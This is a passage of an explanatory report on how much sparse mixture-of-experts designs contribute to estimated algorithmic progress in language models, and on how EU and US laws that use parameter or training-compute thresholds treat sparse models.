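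Extrapolating the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total algorithmic gain of about 22,000-fold. Physical training compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so effective compute, the product of the two, grew about 22 billion-fold. Ho and colleagues caution that their data do not directly show a gain of even 10,000-fold, and that some methods only help at certain scales.

Their data stop in 2023, but later publications still use the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-backed review of the science, cites a 2024 study for an efficiency improvement of 2 to 6 times a year, nearly the same range as Ho and colleagues' interval. It also gives growth in training compute as about 5 times a year for the most compute-intensive models. Together these rates imply that effective compute grows 10 to 30 times a year, so a 2- to 7-fold gain from sparse models equals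 between two and ten months of growth.

Other estimates of the yearly rate are similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 post, compares Ho and colleagues' figure with a guess of about 4 times a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and an estimate of about 3 times a year from falling prices. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used newer models and a different measure of performance. They put 179 models on one capability scale by fitting 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks, treating each score as an S-shaped function of the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. The scale uses no information about dates or compute. They describe their efficiency estimates as higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

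The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, estimated a much higher rate. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* covers models from 2023 to 2025 and 13 score levels on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each level, it fits a line over time to the compute used by models that reached the level with less compute than any earlier model. The median improvement across levels is 16× a year, and a weighted average is 57×. Overall, MIRI expects a 20× improvement in the following year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

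The rates for individual levels vary widely. The compute needed to reach a score of 50 fell by a factor of 2.1 per year, while the compute needed to reach 45 fell by a factor of about 30,000 per year, though that trend covers only seven months. A commenter suggested that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were responsible for the high average. Excluding both lowered the average to 44 and left the median at 16. The commenter accepted this but still thought the method overstated progress, because newer models are more likely to have reasoning training and to suit the benchmarks.

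Unlike Ho and colleagues' estimate, MIRI's figure covers post-training and measures how fast others catch up with an existing capability. A developer who is catching up can train on text written by a better model, which no one at the frontier can do.

### Whether the data include sparse models

Ho and colleagues measured model size by the parameter count that each paper reported, which for a sparse model is normally the total. They excluded five kinds of model, including those with retrieval, pruning or distillation, because these can change the best balance between parameters and data. Sparsity can also change this balance, but sparse models are not among the five. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their formula describes dense Transformers and that GPT-4 is rumoured to be a mixture of experts.

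Estimating a sparse model's training compute from its total parameters instead of its active ones makes algorithmic progress look slower. Suppose a sparse model has 18 times as many total as active parameters and matches a dense model trained with four times as much compute. This is a fourfold improvement in efficiency, but using total parameters overstates the sparse model's compute by a factor of 18 and makes it seem 4.5 times less efficient than the dense one.

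This probably had little effect on the 2024 estimate. More than half of the models were non-Transformers, mostly older recurrent networks, and few developers had published sparse language models by 2023. More importantly, the trend up to 2023 therefore comes largely from dense models and includes little of the gain from sparsity.

Much of the relevant information for the newer benchmark scale is secret. Ho, Denain and colleagues illustrate their capability scores with 17 notable models, from Claude 2.0 to GPT-5. All 17 are closed, and their developers have not published the architectures. Capability scores can be calculated without knowing a model's architecture, but an efficiency estimate also requires its training compute, which outsiders have to estimate for closed models.

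MIRI's data include sparse models. The analysis takes training compute from Epoch AI's database, which counts only active experts, and uses only entries graded "Confident" or "Likely". DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a mixture-of-experts model with the same architecture sizes as V3, is on the efficiency frontier. Its listed training compute is 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the detailed count of 3.7 × 10²⁴ for V3, so the entry is clearly based on active parameters.

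Sparse models can explain only part of MIRI's rate, however. The compute required to reach a score of 25 fell about 210-fold in a year. The trend at that score starts with Llama 3.1 405B, which is dense, and one of its most influential points is EXAONE 4.0, which has only 1.2 billion parameters. Even a sevenfold gain from routing would leave a 30-fold fall to explain, so most of the fall must have come from something else.

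### Why one study uses 2 and another uses 7

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain with known improvements. They trained small Transformers with one improvement removed at a time, and compared how quickly Transformers and LSTMs (the recurrent networks that Transformers displaced) improve with more compute. For sparse models they took a gain of at most 2-fold from the literature instead of running experiments, because routing and load balancing are difficult to get right at small scale.

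The evidence for that cap is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Riquelme and colleagues that found a gain of slightly less than 2, but for image models. Another, by He, suggests substantially less than 2 at equal compute. Muennighoff and colleagues reported larger gains for a sparse language model, but did not compare it with a dense one under controlled conditions. Gundlach and colleagues describe their figures from the literature as conservative bounds, and say that better ways of scaling the number of experts fall outside their study period, which ends in 2023.

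A commenter on the LessWrong post announcing the study *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* objects that a study understates the gain from sparse models if it doesn't tune model size and token count separately for the sparse and dense models. Tian and colleagues made the same objection to older scaling experiments.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, calculate compute from active parameters and take a gain of about 7 from the Switch Transformer experiment. They also compare DeepSeek-V3 (2.79 million chip-hours) with Llama 3.1 405B (30.84 million), a ratio of 11. They consider this comparison less reliable because the two models use different chips and differ in many other methods.

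Most of the gap between Gundlach and colleagues' cap of 2 and Sanderson and colleagues' estimate of 7 comes from the choice of baseline. Switch's speed-up is 7 over a small dense model but 2.5 over a larger one, which is close to the cap. The Switch result that Sanderson and colleagues cite therefore does not justify 7 as a general estimate.

Later evidence may still justify a cap above 2 for current designs. The research organisation Forethought makes this case in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, citing gains of 7 at 10²² FLOP from Tian and colleagues and 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP from *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*. The gain of 20 is doubtful because of that study's training settings, but the gain of 7 comes from a matched pair of models and is harder to dismiss. A cap of 2 may be about right for the sparse models of 2021 to 2023 and too low for those of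 2025.

### Working out the share

Gains from separate improvements multiply, so each one's share of the total is calculated with logarithms. Suppose efficiency triples every year for three years, a 27-fold gain, while the industry switches from dense to sparse models. If the switch doubles efficiency, its share is log 2 ÷ log 27, or 21%, and everything else accounts for a 13.5-fold gain, or 2.4-fold a year. If the switch gives a 7-fold gain, its share is 59%, and everything else accounts for a 3.9-fold gain, or 1.6-fold a year.

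The same calculation for other totals gives:

| Period and total gain | Sparse gain of 2 | Sparse gain of 4 | Sparse gain of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years at 3 times a year (27) | 21% | 42% | 59% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2014–2023 (22,000) | 7% | 14% | 19% |
| MIRI's median, two years at 16 times a year (256) | 13% | 25% | 35% |
| MIRI's weighted average, two years at 57 times a year (about 3,200) | 9% | 17% | 24% |

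These shares are upper limits because they assume that all models were dense at the start of the period and sparse at the end. If the leading models were already sparse at the start, the switch contributed nothing to the trend, although improvements in sparse design may have contributed. The second row is also hypothetical because Ho and colleagues' data probably contain few sparse models.

The shares also depend on the estimated yearly rate of progress. At the slow end of Ho and colleagues' interval, three years of progress give a factor of 5.7, and a gain of 2 accounts for 40% of it. A gain of 7 is more than the total, so other methods would have had to get worse. At the fast end, three years give a factor of 256, and the shares fall to 13% and 35%. The range of the trend estimate therefore matters as much as the disagreement over whether the gain is 2 or 7.

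Gundlach and colleagues' own reconstruction gives sparse models a small share. They account for a total gain of about 3,360 by 2023, made up of three factors:

- 352 from the move from LSTMs to Transformers
- 3.7 from a better balance between model size and training data
- 2.6 from improvements whose benefit does not depend on scale

The factor of 2.6 appears to combine the assumed gain of 2 from sparse models with a measured gain of 1.33 from other changes to the Transformer since 2017. If so, sparse models account for 8.5% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. Replacing the 2 with 7 would raise the total to about 11,800 and the sparse models' share to 21%. It would also reduce the unexplained gap between the total and Ho and colleagues' 22,000 from a factor of 6.5 to 1.9.

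This better match should not count as evidence for 7. If the 22,000 comes almost entirely from dense models, a reconstruction of it should not include a gain from sparsity. Leaving that gain out lowers the reconstructed total to about 1,700 and widens the gap to a factor of 13. Better data or tokenizers, or an error in the extrapolated advantage of Transformers over LSTMs, could explain the gap. Varying that advantage by 25% gives Gundlach and colleagues totals ranging from about 500 to 36,000, even when the predictions are made to match the loss they measured at a small scale.

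Data quality is probably the strongest rival explanation for measured progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of it might come from better data, but warns that changing some assumptions could move some estimates by close to a factor of 10. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, from September 2026, compares improvements in models from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 with improvements in datasets over roughly the same years. A naive reading of the results is that data engineering produced most of the gain. The key model changes the paper names are in optimisers, positional encodings, normalisation and similar components, not routing, so the comparison provides little evidence about how much sparse models contributed.

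### Whether the gain belongs in effective compute

By the usual definition, effective compute includes the gain from sparsity. It measures how many operations the reference methods would have needed for the same result, so operations saved by a router count just as much as those saved by a better optimiser. Leaving the gain out also makes compute a worse guide to performance. Llama 3.1 405B took about 11 times as many operations to train as DeepSeek-V3, yet Sanderson and colleagues describe Llama's performance as comparable or worse. Including a sparse gain of 4 reduces the difference to a factor of 2.7, which better data and other improvements can more easily explain.

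The weakness of this position is that the result depends on the reference method. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of sparse Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last but with the same methods. Compared with dense Transformers, the gain is always twofold, so algorithmic progress is zero. Compared with LSTMs, which benefit less from extra compute, the gain grows by about 63% a year, even though the methods never change. An effective-compute figure therefore needs a named reference method, and for current models a dense Transformer is more informative than an LSTM.

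The estimate of zero assumes that the sparse gain is constant. Tian and colleagues' results suggest that it grows by 25–30% for each tenfold increase in compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, the gain would grow by 17–20% a year even against dense Transformers, or about a sixth of a threefold annual trend. That growth would still come from using more compute rather than from new ideas.

Others would count only part of the gain, because a sparse model saves arithmetic by using more memory and bandwidth. Sanderson and colleagues point out that the idle experts still need memory and storage, and that the chips need fast connections to exchange data between experts. This trade appears as progress in a measure that counts only arithmetic, although a developer who is short of memory gets little benefit from it.

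The size of this effect depends on which resource is measured. In the Switch experiment, the gain over T5-Large was a factor of 3.4 in operations but 2.1 in hours, so an analyst who used the first figure to convert a chip-time budget into effective compute would overstate it by about 60%. The trade is worse for memory. Tian and colleagues' sparse model stored 2.9 times as many parameters as the dense model it matched.

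DeepSeek-V3 shows that the loss in chip time is avoidable. Its advantage over Llama 3.1 405B is about as large in chip-hours as in operations, although its 8-bit arithmetic accounts for some of the chip-hour advantage. Engineering can evidently recover much of the chip time lost to communication. That engineering is also algorithmic progress, but it doesn't show up in a count of operations.

The substitution argument is therefore right about costs, but it does not change estimates of effective compute, which by definition counts operations. The simplest solution is to use the full gain when comparing operations and the smaller gain in time when comparing budgets. Better hardware may also explain part of the growth in the use of sparse models, since the basic method was available in 2017 but large versions need chips with plenty of memory and fast links.

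A third view is that the gain exists only at large scale. Sanderson and colleagues classify mixture-of-experts models as a "compute-dependent" advance, meaning one that gives little or no benefit at small scale and a large benefit with more compute. They say the benefits are greatest in models trained with over 10²³ FLOP, and that smaller sparse models may be worse than well-tuned dense ones because of routing overhead and the difficulty of training specialised experts.

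The study's own estimate of 7 does not come from models trained with 10²³ FLOP. T5-Base, the dense model in the Switch comparison, has 223 million parameters, so it would have to train on about 75 trillion tokens to use that much compute, five times as many as DeepSeek-V3 used. Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge that mixture-of-experts layers helped the much smaller models of 2017. A commenter on a LessWrong post summarising the study, *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities*, objects that the three largest advances in the study all began at tiny scale, though their modern versions probably needed larger experiments.

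Clark and colleagues found the largest gains from sparsity in their smallest models, and Tian and colleagues found that the gains grow only mildly with scale. By contrast, in Gundlach and colleagues' fits, the advantage of Transformers over LSTMs roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. Small experiments do show a gain from sparsity, but they probably understate it for large models with many small experts.

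Whether the gain grows with scale affects forecasts of progress when compute stops growing. A developer restricted to small training runs gets all of a constant gain but only part of one that grows with scale. Using figures from Gundlach and colleagues, Forethought estimates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew but would have doubled only every 13 months with compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The revised version of Gundlach and colleagues' study gives smaller totals than Forethought used, and most of the difference comes from the advantage of Transformers over LSTMs, not from sparse models.

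### Common accounting errors

The largest error is to calculate compute from total parameters and then multiply by an efficiency gain. For DeepSeek-V3 and a sparse gain of 4, the correct effective compute is 3.7 × 10²⁴ × 4, or about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Starting from the total-parameter figure of 6.0 × 10²⁵ gives 2.4 × 10²⁶, which is 16 times too high. The total-parameter figure already includes operations on idle weights, so applying the gain counts the benefit of those weights twice.

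Compute figures that Epoch AI imputed from benchmark scores can distort measures of algorithmic progress. If a sparse model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP has the same scores as a dense model trained with 4 × 10²⁵, the database may list the sparse model at the higher figure. The sparse model then appears no more efficient than the dense one, and the gain disappears from the trend. An analyst who treats the listed figure as physical compute and multiplies it by a gain of 4 counts the gain twice, and gets an effective compute of 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP instead of 4 × 10²⁵.

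MIRI's analysis reduces this risk by leaving out the least certain compute estimates, which also removes closed models such as OpenAI's o1. An estimate labeled "Likely" can still be wrong by a factor of 10, which is more than the whole gain from sparsity. Fitting a trend to many such estimates may average out random errors, but not a consistent tendency to overstate the compute of efficient closed models.

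Multiplying gains that researchers measured separately also overstates the total. Gundlach and colleagues found that the individual improvements from the LSTM to a modern Transformer should have combined to a 21.7-fold gain but produced only a 7.9-fold gain together. The changes made since 2017 produced a 1.33-fold gain instead of the predicted 3.55-fold. They did not test sparse models together with the other improvements, so there is no measured correction for sparse models. Still, an analyst who multiplies a sparse gain by separate gains for better data, optimisers and attention should expect the true total to be lower.

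The error most likely to affect forecasts is treating a one-off gain as part of a yearly rate. In the earlier example, efficiency rose 27-fold in three years, including a sevenfold gain from switching to sparse models. If that trend continues for another three years, the total gain over the six years is 729-fold. If the switch to sparse models cannot be repeated and everything else continues at the same pace, the total is about 104-fold.

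A steady trend can still arise from a series of one-off gains. Ho and colleagues estimated that the Transformer gave a gain of about 7 times, equivalent to nearly two years of progress, and found no clear slowdown in the years after its introduction. The gain from sparse models also came in stages. Artetxe and colleagues found a gain of about 2 times in 2021, and Tian and colleagues found 7 times in 2025. These figures are not fully comparable, but taken at face value they imply that sparse design alone improved by about 1.4 times a year. A forecaster who extends that rate must assume that developers will keep finding better ways to use idle weights.

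## What do laws based on parameters or training compute say about sparse models?

Lawmakers have mostly set thresholds in training compute, but a few provisions refer to parameters instead. For a sparse model, the choice can decide whether a law applies. The main rules in the European Union and the United States are:

| Rule | What it measures | Level | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, recital 98 | Parameters | 1 billion | In force, as a guide to interpretation |
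| European Commission guidelines | FLOP | 10²³ | Indicative, not binding |
| AI Act, Article 51 | FLOP | 10²⁵ | In force |
| AI Act, Annex XIII | Parameters, among other criteria | No figure | In force |
| California, SB 53 | Integer or floating-point operations | 10²⁶ | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Operations | 10²⁶ | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Operations, and parameters in a definition | 10²⁶, and "tens of billions" | Revoked in January 2025 |
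| US AI Diffusion Framework | Operations | 10²⁶ | Rescission announced in May 2025 |

The provisions that mention parameters do not specify whether to count total or active ones.

### Which models count as general-purpose

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks, to write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The legal definition of these models contains no number. However, recital 98, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, treats a model as general enough if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision (learning to predict parts of the data from other parts).

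Recital 98 of the EU AI Act refers to models "with at least a billion of parameters", which most naturally means all the weights a model stores. On that reading, a developer could bring a sparse model above the threshold by adding experts, without increasing the computation per token.

In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission uses training compute instead of parameter count. Its indicative criterion is that the model took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission prefers compute because it combines the number of parameters and the number of training examples in one figure, which is typically proportional to their product. For a sparse model, this proportionality holds only if active parameters are counted.

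The Commission chose 10²³ FLOP because developers typically use about that much to train a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset. By the usual formula, that is enough to train such a model on about 17 trillion tokens. A sparse model with 1 billion active and 18 billion total parameters would reach the threshold after the same number of tokens. A sparse model with the same ratio of total to active parameters but only 1 billion in total would need about 300 trillion tokens, far more than developers normally use.

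The draft guidelines had a lower threshold of 10²² FLOP, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick. The draft's examples included several models trained with less than 10²³ FLOP. The Commission dropped these examples because academic groups and research non-profits had trained the models purely for research, so they did not represent the models the Act should cover.

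Tian and colleagues trained two research models, one sparse and one dense, that reached almost the same loss. The sparse model has 17.5 billion total parameters and took about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, while the dense model has 6.1 billion and took 3.7 × 10²² FLOP. Both exceed the recital's mark of a billion parameters, but the draft compute threshold would have included only the dense model, and the final threshold includes neither.

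Even among dense models, one with fewer parameters can take more compute to train. One of the Commission's examples has only 600 million parameters but exceeds 10²³ FLOP because its developer used 36 trillion training tokens. Another has 3.8 billion parameters and stays below 10²³ FLOP. For sparse models, estimating compute from total parameters also overstates it by a factor equal to the ratio of total to active parameters.

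The criterion allows exceptions in both directions. A model trained with less than 10²³ FLOP still counts as general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks, while one trained with 10²⁴ FLOP only to transcribe speech does not.

### The presumption of systemic risk

Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties, including evaluating their models, protecting them against cyberattacks and reporting serious incidents. A model belongs to this class if the Commission designates it or if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities when its cumulative training compute is greater than 10²⁵ FLOP. The article does not distinguish between dense and sparse models.

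The threshold is especially important for open-weight models, which include most large sparse models with published sizes. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are normally exempt from some documentation duties, but not if the model has systemic risk.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Developers plan their computing resources in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before a large training run starts. If the estimate is below 10²⁵ FLOP, they must keep monitoring it. A notification should give the compute to two significant figures and explain the estimation method.

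A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, but must supply the evidence. The Commission strongly advises providers to include details such as the model's architecture and number of parameters, and will consider how far the training compute exceeds the threshold. Sparsity is unlikely to help a provider's case, since a sparse model usually performs better than a dense one trained with the same compute. The additional duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the argument.

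### How the Commission counts operations

The annex to the guidelines explains how to estimate training compute. The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. There is also no formal technical standard. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models.

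Providers may use chip-hours, the architecture or any other suitable method. The general architecture-based rule is

training compute = number of full passes × operations in each full pass

where a full pass is one forward and one backward pass through the network. The annex gives the shortcut 6 × total parameters × tokens only for "some dense" large language models.

The annex does not mention mixture-of-experts models, and only its use of the word "dense" suggests that some models work differently. The general rule still counts the training compute of mixture-of-experts models correctly, because idle experts perform no operations in a pass. For DeepSeek-V3, it gives a total of about a third of the systemic-risk threshold.

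A provider that overlooked the word "dense" could mistakenly enter a sparse model's total parameters, and the worked examples do little to prevent this. Six use the shortcut and two use chip-hours, and the annex does not describe any of the models as sparse. Adding a worked example for a sparse model would make the rule much clearer.

The annex also misstates when the shortcut is safe for dense models. A footnote treats a model as large enough when its parameter count is well above a twelfth of its context length in tokens, but Kaplan and colleagues' analysis compares context length with the width of the model's vectors. Any model with a billion parameters therefore meets the Commission's condition, even with a context of a million tokens, where comparisons between tokens can account for most of the computation.

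An estimate must be accurate, in the provider's best judgement, to within 30% of the reported figure. The simple formula with active parameters meets this standard for DeepSeek-V3. A chip-hour estimate that assumes 40% of the 8-bit peak is about twice the detailed count, so it does not meet the standard. A developer can avoid this error by measuring utilisation during training.

The 30% error margin does not lower the threshold. A provider's duty to notify depends on its own estimate, so a model estimated at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP does not trigger the duty, even though a 30% error could put its true compute at 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

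The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision, so training a sparse model in 8-bit arithmetic doesn't lower the count. The annex instructs providers who estimate from chip-hours to use the chip's peak speed, but doesn't specify which number format's peak. Its example uses the H100's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations per second.

That example also shows the risk of guessing utilisation. The Commission assumes 50% utilisation for a one-billion-parameter language model that took 370,000 chip-hours, which gives 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. A model of that size would need about 108 trillion tokens to use that much compute under the shortcut formula, three times the largest dataset in the other examples. Either the true utilisation was far lower or the chip-hours included other work. The same assumption could be even less accurate for a sparse model, because its chips tend to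 spend more time communicating.

The training-compute count covers all compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. For the 10²⁵ threshold, it also covers other work that improves the model, such as generating non-public synthetic training data, including samples the developer later discards. Generating data requires only forward passes, so a sparse model uses about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token. DeepSeek-V3's extra prediction module should also count, because it helps update the weights that remain after training.

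When counting training compute, providers can leave out evaluations, failed experiments whose results they discard, the training of reward models and recomputation done to save memory. They can also leave out the training of a parent model used for distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. The compute used to train a very large model therefore does not count toward the total for a small sparse model distilled from it.

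### Sparse models built from existing weights

The Commission treats reused weights differently from distillation. If a developer creates a model by combining existing weights or training them further, the compute that produced those weights counts towards the new model's total.

This affects sparse upcycling, a common way of building sparse models. The developer takes a trained dense model, copies each feed-forward network several times to create the experts, adds a router and continues training. The copies become different as they process different tokens. This method saves compute because the experts start with what the dense model has learned.

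Suppose training the dense model took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and then training the sparse model took another 3 × 10²⁴. The second run is less than a third of the systemic-risk threshold, but the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, so the model falls under the Act's presumption of systemic risk. Making eight copies of each feed-forward network should not multiply the dense model's training compute by eight, because the developer did that training only once.

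The rule has a larger effect if the experts come from separate models, as in the earlier example of ten models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP each. Erben and colleagues would count only one of the ten runs, but the Commission's wording covers the compute used to train all the combined weights, so the total would be at least 10²⁶ FLOP. Here the Commission did not follow the advice in the study prepared for it, and its rule is closer to the Frontier Model Forum's.

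The guidelines do not address how the rule applies if a developer reuses only a few weights, such as the embeddings. Counting the whole original training run would attribute a great deal of compute to a small part of the new model, but there is no obvious way to divide the run's compute among its weights.

Another complication arises when a different company does the conversion. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose the original is a dense model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP:

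| Compute used for the conversion | More than a third of the original? | Combined compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | No | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Yes | 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

In the second case, the converting company becomes a provider, and the model exceeds the threshold once the original compute is included. In the first case, the combined compute also exceeds the threshold, but the company would not normally count as a provider, and the original developer did not carry out the conversion. The two rules therefore seem to leave a gap. The gap also applies to dense modifications, but sparse upcycling is a natural example because it can produce a much larger and more capable model from existing weights.

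The one-third rule also requires a correct compute figure for the original model. For DeepSeek-V3, a third of the detailed count is about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A company that calculated compute from total parameters would put the limit at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and could modify the model enough to become a provider without realising it.

If the company doesn't know the original compute and cannot estimate it, the limit becomes a third of the relevant legal threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for any other general-purpose model. If DeepSeek-V3 is treated as a model without systemic risk, this fallback limit would be about 37 times lower than the one based on its actual compute. The fallback should rarely apply to sparse models with published sizes and token counts.

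### Designation below the threshold

The European Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk even if its training compute is below 10²⁵ FLOP, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It bases the decision on the criteria in Annex XIII. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, these include the quality or size of the dataset, the number of registered users and the number of parameters. The Commission adds in its FAQ that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

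Designation is important for sparse models because notification depends mainly on compute. The Commission notes that, until it adopts further rules, providers must notify it only if they cross the compute threshold or use enough compute to modify a high-impact model. A sparse model trained with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP might match the most advanced models and so meet the legal definition of high-impact capabilities, but its compute alone would not oblige the provider to notify the Commission. The Commission would have to find such a model through its own monitoring or the scientific panel.

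Annex XIII sets no minimum number of parameters, so the Commission weighs the figure alongside the other criteria. Its effect on sparse models is the opposite of a compute test's, as a comparison of two models shows:

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (dense) | 405 billion | 405 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V3 (sparse) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

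A rule that applied above 500 billion total parameters would cover DeepSeek-V3 but not Llama, whereas the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold covers Llama but not DeepSeek-V3. A limit on active parameters would rank the two models in the same order as training compute does, but it would ignore the number of training tokens.

When deciding whether to designate a model, the Commission would learn more from seeing both its total and active parameter counts than from a single figure, because their ratio shows how misleading a comparison with dense models might be.

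A provider with new reasons can ask the Commission to reassess a designation after six months. The Commission has had the power to designate models since August 2025 and to impose fines since August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Such requests could help the office obtain the active parameter counts and token numbers that developers do not publish.

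### The review of the EU threshold

The Commission can change the 10²⁵ figure without a new law, by adopting a delegated act (a form of secondary legislation). Article 51(3), in the text on ai-act-law.eu, requires it to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and lists "algorithmic improvements" as an example of a relevant development. Routing is one such improvement.

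Two concerns have driven the debate. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes a statement that developers have probably trained large numbers of models above the threshold, while DeepSeek has shown that frontier capabilities are possible with less compute. The speaker wanted the Commission to adjust the threshold over time and supplement it with benchmarks. A higher threshold would cover fewer models, but it would still miss capable models trained with less compute.

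Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany pressed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, together with a mechanism for rebutting the presumption. The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025 and preferred to keep the question separate from its wider simplification of digital rules.

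According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note from early 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities but set aside work on systemic-risk criteria. It was unclear whether that ruled out adopting the criteria during the year. Delaying them could matter more for sparse models than the level of the threshold, because criteria other than compute are the main way to identify a capable model that used relatively little compute.

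By April 2026, the Commission had still not committed to a change, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the existing threshold in the following months. A wider amendment of the AI Act entered into force in July 2026 and postponed many rules for high-risk AI systems. However, the systemic-risk duties for general-purpose models stayed on their original timetable (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

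### Rules in the United States

American rules have generally used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The definition does not use parameter counts or distinguish sparse models from dense ones. Because it counts operations used in training, experts add nothing to the total while idle. DeepSeek-V3 would need about 27 times as much training compute to qualify.

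The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A developer that converts its own dense model into a sparse one would therefore have to add the compute from both runs, as in the EU. The definition addresses sparse models assembled from several existing ones less explicitly than the Commission's guidelines do.

SB 53's strictest duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. This revenue test does not depend on a model's architecture, but a model below the compute threshold is not covered, however high its developer's revenue. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether the legislature should update the law's definitions.

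New York's RAISE Act also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 required the compute to cost more than $100 million too, but it covered models distilled from a frontier model if their own compute cost more than $5 million. The distillation rule would have captured some efficient sparse models that the operations threshold misses. DeepSeek priced the chip time for DeepSeek-V3 at about $5.6 million, so a model with a similar budget could have been covered if its developer had distilled it from a frontier model. Later amendments moved the law closer to California's, partly by adopting its $500 million revenue test.

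Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, used both parameter counts and training compute. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly as one that contains at least tens of billions of parameters and could pose a serious risk to security or public health. Until the government set more detailed technical conditions, developers had to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if they trained mainly on biological sequence data.

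The verb "contains" suggests that the order's parameter test referred to total parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 284 billion total parameters, would have met it. If the test had counted only active parameters, the model's 13 billion would have made it a borderline case. However, reporting depended on compute, so a model could pass the parameter test by a wide margin without triggering the duty to report. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

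The AI Diffusion Framework, which the US Commerce Department issued that same month, applied the 10²⁶ figure to export controls on model weights. It covered only closed-weight models, so it would not have restricted open sparse models such as DeepSeek-V3 or Kimi K3, no matter how much compute their developers used to train them. The department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework.

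## Do sparse models escape training-compute thresholds?

People who say that sparse models escape compute thresholds may mean that the operation count is correct but understates what the model can do, and the evidence for this is good. They may instead mean that regulators count the operations wrongly, for which the evidence is poor, or that developers choose sparse designs to stay below the threshold, for which there is almost no evidence.

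### Is the operation count wrong?

The FLOP count for DeepSeek-V3 is sound, since the detailed figure of 3.7 × 10²⁴ fits the chip-hours that DeepSeek published. Those chip-hours could amount to 10²⁵ FLOP only if the chips had averaged more than half of their 8-bit peak.

The common mistakes in estimating a sparse model's training compute mostly make the estimate too high. Counting total instead of active parameters makes DeepSeek-V3's estimate 16 times too high, and assuming a dense model's hardware utilisation roughly doubles it. A regulator who made these mistakes would place too many sparse models over the threshold. The main error in the other direction comes from the shortcut formula, which leaves out attention's comparisons between tokens. These account for about 12% of DeepSeek-V3's operations.

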